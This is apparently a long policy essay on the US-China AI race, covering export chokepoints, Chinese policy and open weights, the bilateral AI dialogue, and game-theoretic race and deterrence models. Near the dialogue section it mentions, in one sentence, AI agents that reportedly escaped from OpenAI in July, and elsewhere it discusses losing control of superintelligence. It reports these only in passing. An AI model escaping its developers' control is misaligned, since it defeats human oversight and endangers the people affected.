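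The Netherlands has used its position most. It blocked exports of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the company's more advanced deep-ultraviolet ones. SMIC still relies on older equipment, which is the clearest example of another country's export policy holding back Chinese AI. However, the United States pressed for the restrictions, and the Dutch might not have imposed them without that pressure.

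The Dutch lose sales because of these restrictions, although China still provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, mostly from machines the rules allowed. The Dutch also risk retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in October 2025, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order the next month.

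A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines would be slow to hurt an American developer. TSMC and other chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have, so the ban would mainly delay new factories. The United States could also retaliate at once, because ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego. Germany could block the machines too, since Zeiss makes their mirrors, but it would face similar difficulties.

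Taiwan could act much faster. At the growth rate Epoch found, the world's AI compute doubles about every nine months. If TSMC stopped supplying advanced chips, then after nine months American developers would have about half the compute they had expected. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that would put them 3.25 months behind where they would otherwise have been, and after a year and a half they would be 6.5 months behind. They could reduce the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training, and TSMC's factory in Arizona could supply some replacements.

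Taiwan seems very unlikely to halt chip shipments to American companies to slow down AI developers such as OpenAI, because doing so would severely harm Taiwan. North American customers provide more than 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. A halt would also help Chinese developers catch up, because Huawei has its chips made in China.

Taiwan has used export controls on chips against Chinese companies and South Africa. In June 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. That September it announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, then suspended them within days. But TSMC had earlier made chips for Huawei, which shows that even a country with one dominant manufacturer can fail to detect who the customer is.

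South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron is the only other large producer. A South Korean export ban could disrupt Nvidia's production within months, once stocks ran out. But the two companies would lose their best customers, and both need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China. The United States imposed the existing restriction on selling this memory to China, and South Korea is not known to have withheld memory from an AI developer on its own initiative.

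Japan used such a measure against South Korea in July 2019, when it tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that Korean companies bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. The companies kept production going by using their stocks and finding other sources, while the Korean government paid for domestic substitutes. Replacing a chemical is much easier than replacing a lithography machine, but the case shows that using a chokepoint encourages the target to find alternatives.

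### Blocking data centres and customers

Malaysia's leverage depends on Chinese companies needing compute outside China. The sharp fall in Chinese server imports after Malaysia's 2025 permit rule suggests that it can act quickly. Malaysia could go further and stop Chinese companies from renting the servers that stay in the country, but its data centres would lose customers and it would anger China, its largest trading partner. American developers have most of their compute at home, so Malaysia could do them little harm.

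The Gulf states could matter more to American developers if the United States ran short of electricity. The UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus could power about a third of the chips America makes in 2026, if the earlier estimate that they will all need 14 gigawatts is right. But the UAE would first have to build the campus and fill it with chips that need American licences. For now Washington has more leverage over the UAE than the reverse, as the limits on Emirati cooperation with China show.

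The European Union can restrict AI developers' access to its market. Under its AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to meet documentation and copyright rules since August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations have extra duties, including running safety tests and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model. In principle, these powers apply equally to companies based outside the EU.

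Little is known yet about how frontier developers respond to those powers, but older cases show what such leverage can achieve. In spring 2023 Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. OpenAI then restored it with clearer privacy information and an age check. The regulator changed how OpenAI treated Italian customers, but there is no sign that it slowed the development of OpenAI's next model.

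Companies can also respond to regulation by withholding their products. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans then lose the product, while the developer loses revenue but can continue training models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American laboratories earn a growing share of their income abroad, so the lost revenue could still be large enough to matter.

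Controlling market access gives a state even less leverage over a model that a company uses only for its own research. It also does little to restrict open-weight models. When Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, anybody could still download the weights.

### Acting together

Any of these states that tried to restrain an American developer would face retaliation alone. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate together for guaranteed access to frontier models. They want producing countries to publish their criteria for restricting access, consult allies first and exempt defenders of critical systems. ASML's and TSMC's positions could help these states bargain. The plan aims to keep American models available and would not slow their development.

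A promise of access, however, may not hold in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski's own example is Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built despite decades of alliance with the United States, because it could never be sure that Washington would keep GPS available. If governments trust American assurances about AI no more than that, they will pay for domestic alternatives anyway.

Some critics think the danger of losing access is exaggerated, because open models spread and export controls can be evaded. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control that fails slowly can still hurt a state that loses access for months. They answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. They also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Their case still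 relies heavily on one episode that lasted less than three weeks.

Belfield proposes a more ambitious plan that would use access to chips to enforce common safety rules. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier training. Members would register every advanced chip, track who owned it and carry out random audits. Countries without an approved regulatory system could not import the chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project.

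This would give middle powers a say in decisions that American companies now make alone, and sharing enforcement would make it harder to punish any one of them. But it needs the consent of the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts most of the developers. Without that consent, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to deny chips to the country they rely on for defence. The middle powers' interests also differ. ASML and TSMC profit from the AI boom, the Gulf states want more chips, and France wants Mistral to grow.

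Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He says the case for them would weaken if developers could make frontier models with much less compute or spread training over many small sites. A coalition that took five years to form would be far too slow for a gap of six or seven months. It could matter more if chips remain scarce into the 2030s, but by then China may be making its own chips in large numbers, in which case a Western chip ban would affect it much less.

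## What the Chinese government and laboratories say and do

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. People who describe an AI race assume that the Chinese government wants what OpenAI and Anthropic want, the most capable general-purpose model as soon as possible. If Chan is right, Beijing may not mind being six months behind, but if he is wrong, China is pursuing the same goal as those companies with fewer chips.

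### What the plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target for the size of the core AI industry at each date, rising to more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030.

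The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, focuses more on the use of AI. Its headline targets are adoption rates for applications such as AI devices and agents of above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Neither document sets a date for building AGI.

Other official wording is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, a committee of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, which is a fair description of ChatGPT, launched by OpenAI five months earlier. Readers may therefore take the phrase as a sign of a Chinese AGI programme or as a comment on chatbots, depending on what they expect.

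Plans like these are good evidence of what Beijing rewards its officials for. A provincial government with an adoption target will spend money on adoption. But the plans reveal little about what the leadership would do with a capability that China doesn't have yet, and a secret programme could exist without appearing in them.

Speeches are even weaker evidence, particularly those given to foreign audiences. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping praised openness and said that AI must always remain "under human control". Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, suspects that the praise for openness was meant to placate foreigners. He compares it to Xi's 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum. Xi presented China there as a counterweight to American tariffs, but later used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia.

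Security officials sound more worried. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). He also warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. Those warnings could justify building a Chinese equivalent, restricting Chinese models, or both.

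### What the founders want

Chinese founders talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and that the American ban on advanced chips was a problem for it but money had never been. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot to pursue AGI too. Founders have an interest in talking this way, because it attracts researchers and investors in Beijing as it does in San Francisco.

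Some leading figures at Chinese laboratories have made comments that are less flattering to their own companies, which makes the comments more credible. In January 2026 Tang Jie of Z.ai told a conference in Beijing that the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. He said OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while his own company used most of its compute to serve customers.

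This supports the view that China's laboratories want frontier models and lack the chips. Chan partly agrees, giving the shortage of compute and capital as one reason for the industry's focus on efficiency and adoption, alongside Beijing's priorities. A laboratory that can't afford the largest training runs will work on cheaper models even if its founder wants to build frontier ones.

### Where the money and chips go

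Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Chan. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Chinese government's new $138 billion venture capital fund is meant to invest over 20 years and also covers other technologies. Robotics is one of its main targets. Local governments have also helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. This spending fits Chan's view that Beijing puts industrial use first.

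Beijing's effort to make its own chips fits either view, since the government would need them whether it wanted to train AGI or to put AI in every factory and run models for millions of users. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei want to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years.

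The offer of Nvidia's H200 comes closer to separating the two aims. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips for delivery in 2026, but Beijing told AI companies to hold off. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

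Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Huawei's market, accepting slower progress at its own laboratories. It would have taken the chips if it had expected the next two years to be decisive. But it gave up less than it appears, because Chinese companies could still rent better Nvidia chips abroad. The American conditions on H200 sales may also have deterred some buyers.

The state appears to put industrial use and independence first, while the leading laboratories want to reach the frontier. Because the laboratories train the models, their ambitions matter more for the size of the gap, as long as the government lets them pursue those ambitions.

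Claude Mythos may have brought the two sides closer. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a complaint by Chinese analysts at the consulting firm IDC that Anthropic had shut Chinese companies out of Project Glasswing. China's banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos found flaws, but they would have to find and repair those flaws without Mythos. So even a government that cares only about industry has a reason to want a model as strong as Mythos.

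Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, argued that if American companies stop selling their best models publicly, trailing laboratories will lose the chance to distil them and will struggle even to find out how those models solve problems. Founder Park didn't mention China by name, but its argument implies that Chinese laboratories depend more on American releases than Chinese officials admit.

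### Why the laboratories publish their weights

Publishing weights helps a Chinese laboratory find customers abroad. A foreign company may not want to send its data to a little-known start-up in Beijing, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. This also suits a developer short of chips, because it doesn't have to run the model for those customers. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Liang said in his 2024 interview that publishing research earns respect, which helps DeepSeek recruit, and that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage.

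The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party believe the Chinese state has a strategy to make the world depend on its technology. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making it hard for customers to leave. The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which the committees take as a sign that China has begun to profit from this dependence.

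This evidence shows that Beijing supports open weights and hopes to gain from them, but not that it started the practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing weights in 2023, well before open source became part of AI Plus.

The companies may also have tightened their licences simply because they need money. Schneider notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai lack a second business that profits when models are free, as Nvidia's chip business does. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January and presented themselves to investors as companies that sell access to models. In July Schneider saw no coordinated national plan to undercut American AI companies with free models, though he thought one might be emerging. Commercial pressure could therefore lead some laboratories to stop releasing free models, even without an order from Beijing.

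### What it would take for Beijing to stop them

The Chinese government would need little new law to restrict powerful AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, already makes companies register AI services that could influence public opinion, and it could add a test of the models' hacking ability. The government also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. It added recommendation algorithms to the list in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Adding the weights of powerful models could stop a company from putting them on a foreign website.

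Informal pressure might be enough. Chinese developers talk to regulators regularly, and they remember that Beijing halted the financial company Ant's share sale in 2020 and removed the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores in 2021.

Under a ban, China would lose goodwill and influence among foreign developers, and its laboratories would lose users. Schneider thinks security concerns will eventually prevail because the benefits of openness are spread thinly across the Chinese government, while the harms fall on security agencies that don't want to give everyone a hacking tool.

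A serious attack on Chinese companies with a Chinese model would probably settle the matter. ChinaTalk notes that state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity and could be the first victims. A similar attack took place in South Korea in late September and early October, when an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports that the House committees cite.

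### When a Chinese model reaches Mythos's level

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* set out three ways Beijing might handle such a model. The first is to let the company release it. Foreign companies would adopt it quickly, but hackers everywhere would gain a better tool.

Under the second option, staged access, ministries and important state companies would receive the model first and use it to repair their own systems. Trusted private companies would get it next, and the public would eventually get a weaker version. In ChinaTalk's scenario the process takes many months, because any official who approves the release shares the blame if something goes wrong.

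The third option is to lock the model down, with the state keeping the full version for government and military use and giving the public a weakened one. Irene Zhang, who considers this the most likely outcome, notes that China kept its early nuclear weapons programme secret and built hidden arms factories in remote regions. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory, because satellite pictures don't show what chips a data centre holds or how heavily they are used. Keeping the researchers quiet would be harder, since the best ones form a small community and many have worked abroad.

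Of ChinaTalk's four writers, Zhang put the chance of the lockdown at 45 per cent, and the other three put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Those three gave staged access a 45 to 65 per cent chance and release a 20 to 45 per cent chance. One of them had raised his estimate for release after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without visible official scrutiny.

In July, Chinese regulators were considering whether to bar future powerful models from public release or restrict them to domestic use, according to Reuters. An October proposal on exports would cover only AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. By early December, the Chinese government was not known to have adopted any of these options as a general rule.

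The two Chinese models with the best claim to match Mythos Preview at hacking, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have both come out with open weights. Although the companies showed some restraint, these releases are closest to ChinaTalk's first option. They are some evidence against the writers who expected the state to control access from the start, though neither model has clearly matched Mythos in other respects. They provide little evidence for or against Zhang's prediction, because a model that Beijing had successfully hidden would leave no public trace.

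Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, may provide better evidence. If Z.ai publishes the weights, Beijing is probably still willing to accept the risk. If it doesn't, outsiders will struggle to tell whether regulators intervened or Z.ai wanted more paying customers.

### Refusing chips and restricting minerals

Beijing's refusal to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips reduces Nvidia's sales and helps Huawei, but it does not slow American AI. If anything, it leaves more chips for American developers.

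China's controls on rare earths are more powerful. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of these 17 metals. Manufacturers use them in strong magnets for electric motors, hard disks and some of the moving parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them. The following month, Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

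That October China announced much broader rules. Companies in other countries would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. Officials would decide case by case on licences for goods used to make the most advanced chips or to do AI research with possible military uses. China was claiming the same kind of power over foreign companies that the United States uses to stop Dutch and Taiwanese companies from supplying Huawei.

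Weeks later, as part of a trade truce, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its new restrictions on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Rare earths thus helped China weaken an American export control, the clearest success any state has had in resisting American chip policy.

They would be less useful for slowing American AI developers. Finished chips contain very little rare-earth material, so a complete cut-off would mainly delay new chip factories, as a Dutch ban on lithography machines would. It would probably hurt carmakers and arms companies first, and it would speed up the opening of mines and refineries elsewhere.

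The truce now lasts until 10 January 2027. Critical minerals and AI chips were the two main disputes when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to HeadTopics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US government had announced restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies.

HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but that the official Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips. In that account, Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage differences they couldn't yet resolve. Beijing may be saving its threats for the negotiations over the truce.

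### The dialogue with Washington

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

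The White House and China's State Council announced the dialogue in nearly identical words but gave it different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's announcement did not use it. Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither requires a developer to do anything.

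Beyond their dialogue, the Chinese and US governments also differ on international regulation. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

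Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more detailed Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the September talks had been too short for such details.

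Bessent's plans were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful even between rivals, because sharing a test for dangerous hacking ability doesn't reveal how to build a better model.

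After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account said only that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, and named no limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding might cover far more, or it might be Bessent's reading of a general remark.

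UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round settled any open questions about the incident channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or an AI-enabled break-in would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end of the channel.

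If an AI agent like the ones that escaped from OpenAI in July broke into a Chinese power company, the channel could help Washington explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. For now, the channel could do little more than that. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

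## What race models say about one developer's restraint

Without a US-China agreement on limits, each developer has to decide alone how much care to take while its rivals keep working. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*.

### A race in which care costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

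c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

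Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − Δ. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, its expected payoff is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

s − Δ = s(1 − e)

which gives s = Δ/e. At any higher safety level the follower would overtake, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is the formula in the paper.

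With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts an even chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.24 by holding back.

One unit of lead in the model is the time a developer would save by dropping every precaution. If that time were 20 months, a lead of 0.3 would be six months, close to the measured American lead over China. If it were only ten months, the same six months would be a lead of 0.6, and the leader could take every precaution and still win. Nobody has measured how much time precautions add, so the model can't show which case is closer to the truth.

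The leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, which may be another American company, as OpenAI was when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. If the runner-up is two months behind, Δ is 0.1 on the 20-month scale and the leader's safety level drops to 0.17. In this model, an American developer reduces safety mainly because of competition from other American developers. Rules that bound all of them equally would let the leader be more careful, even if China never joined.

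In the model's worked example, if the leader took every precaution regardless of its rivals, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader would lose the race, but the risk of disaster would fall from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. The leader would still prefer to compete, because it values the follower's likely success at only 0.28, against 0.5 for winning itself. The fall in risk depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the leader does and cutting only as much safety as it must. If the follower's safety level were below 0.5 out of habit or ignorance, the leader's restraint would make a disaster more likely.

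Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities range over two units, twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. It gives the chance of disaster in per cent:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
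| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in this model. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough to who wins, because the weak teams that take the biggest risks are then less likely to win.

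Information raises the risk because a leader that sees a close rival knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Public benchmarks put today's developers nearer the right-hand column, though some information about unreleased models stays hidden.

The model treats each team's capability as fixed. It leaves out the effect that Sheehan's water-skier illustrates, so it probably overstates how much a careful leader has to give up.

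### Two games with different advice

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks whether the countries are really in an arms race at all. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, imagines two players who can each build a powerful AI or hold off. Building costs one unit. A player that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units and nobody takes anything. The payoffs to one player are:

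| This player | Rival | No danger | Even chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds off | Holds off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds off | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds off | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no danger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the rival does, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. With an even chance of disaster, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which a player should hold off if the rival holds off and build if the rival builds. Players who doubt each other may therefore still build. If disaster is certain, nobody has a reason to build.

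If the rival holds off, building has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, where p is the probability of disaster, and is better than holding off if p is below 45 per cent. If the rival also builds, building has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p, compared with −10 for holding off, and is better if p is below 90 per cent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 per cent.

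Grace stresses that she made these numbers up, and changing them can move the boundary a long way. If the loss from a disaster were 100 units instead of ten, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Under her original payoffs, someone who accepts that estimate should build AI regardless of what the rival does, but with the larger loss, that person is close to the boundary.

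Both governments also have to hold this belief. If Beijing put the danger at 10 per cent and Washington put it at 60 per cent, under Grace's original payoffs Beijing would build whatever Washington did, and Washington's best response would be to build too. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore change both countries' choices where a promise from one of them would not. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" matches the no-danger column, in which holding off is a mistake even if the rival keeps a promise to do the same.

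### One willing developer among many

Several companies could publish a dangerous model, and it can take only one willing company for that to happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone means well.

Suppose several developers each have a model whose weights would do more harm than good if published. Each developer estimates the effect, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic developer then decides for everyone, because nobody can recall the weights. If each has a probability p of misjudging the effect so badly, the chance that at least one of N developers publishes is

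1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the true harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), the chance that any one developer publishes, p, is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 50 per cent with four developers and 82 per cent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. Many other people could have done so and hadn't, but his decision was enough to start a plague of rabbits.

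Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". Developers could pool their evidence, defer to the group, or require a much higher estimate of the benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, an agent that is one of four should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the principle's proponents admit history doesn't clearly support it. The principle would have stopped Austin, but it might also have stopped people who were right when everybody else was wrong.

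The formula assumes independent errors. AI developers read many of the same test results, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and ten companies may behave more like three or four independent ones. But developers also want customers, and a company that needs money may publish a model it knows to be risky.

The curse also applies in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If a treaty requires every signature, one government that wrongly thinks the treaty is harmful can block it.

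How much one developer willing to release a model can undo the restraint of others depends on when it becomes able to build one. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to expect withholding to fail eventually, but a developer with a model like Mythos Preview may only need withholding to last until software companies have fixed their products.

### Whether slowing down is futile

Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. In response, she lists valuable technologies that countries have slowed or barely used over safety or ethical concerns. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries refrain from genetically altering human babies, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and might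 gain an advantage by doing it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who did.

These cases show that people sometimes refrain from developing a technology despite economic pressure. But they are not similar enough to AI to support Grace's argument, because no government saw a rival's strep vaccine as a military threat. Gene-edited babies would also take decades to benefit the country that produced them, while a better AI model benefits its owner within months.

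Her more original argument is about safety research that rivals can use. In one of her spreadsheet models, AI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of destroying humanity and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into speed, and even if its AI is safe, the opponent has a 5 per cent chance of using it badly. A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work also protects the opponent's AI. Grace finds that the player should still choose safety.

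In a rough calculation where both players race, each wins half the time, and the chance of a good outcome is 86 per cent multiplied by 97.5 per cent, or about 84 per cent. If one player devotes itself to safety instead, the risks from the winner's AI halve, and the chance rises to 93 per cent multiplied by 95 per cent, or about 88 per cent. Racing gives the better chance if less than about a sixth of the safety work helps the rival. A company that wants its restraint to do some good therefore has a reason to publish its safety methods but keep secret the methods that make its models more capable.

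Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. China could use the same excuse, citing its fear of the United States.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want America to race, but argue that these are reasons not to. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would have a reason to attack the American project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would also be catastrophic, because it could defeat the state that built it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

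Given those dangers, Katzke and Futerman say, both countries should prefer that neither builds it. They call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold off and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding off is then the better choice if a country thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

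That figure comes from the large gap between 10 and 2. In Grace's game with an even chance of disaster, a country needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Both games are stag hunts, so calling the situation a trust dilemma doesn't show how much trust is enough. Calling it that also assumes that each government fears its own AI more than it wants to win. A president who was confident of controlling the system might value winning alone far above mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

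Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows that even a government that takes the danger seriously may race. In it, the American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, although some chance of cheating would remain.

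### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't match a rival's AI might still be able to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

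The argument starts from the same military advantage as Katzke and Futerman's. A nuclear power could not trust a rival whose AI might make nuclear deterrence useless, so it would hack the rival's project and, if that failed, attack the data centres. If every government expects this, rushing ahead becomes less attractive.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that governments threaten sabotage mainly against AI research that runs without human involvement, which it calls an intelligence recursion. Governments would tell each other how they would escalate, from minor disruption to more serious attacks. They would also allow inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres, which are easy targets for now because they are enormous and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

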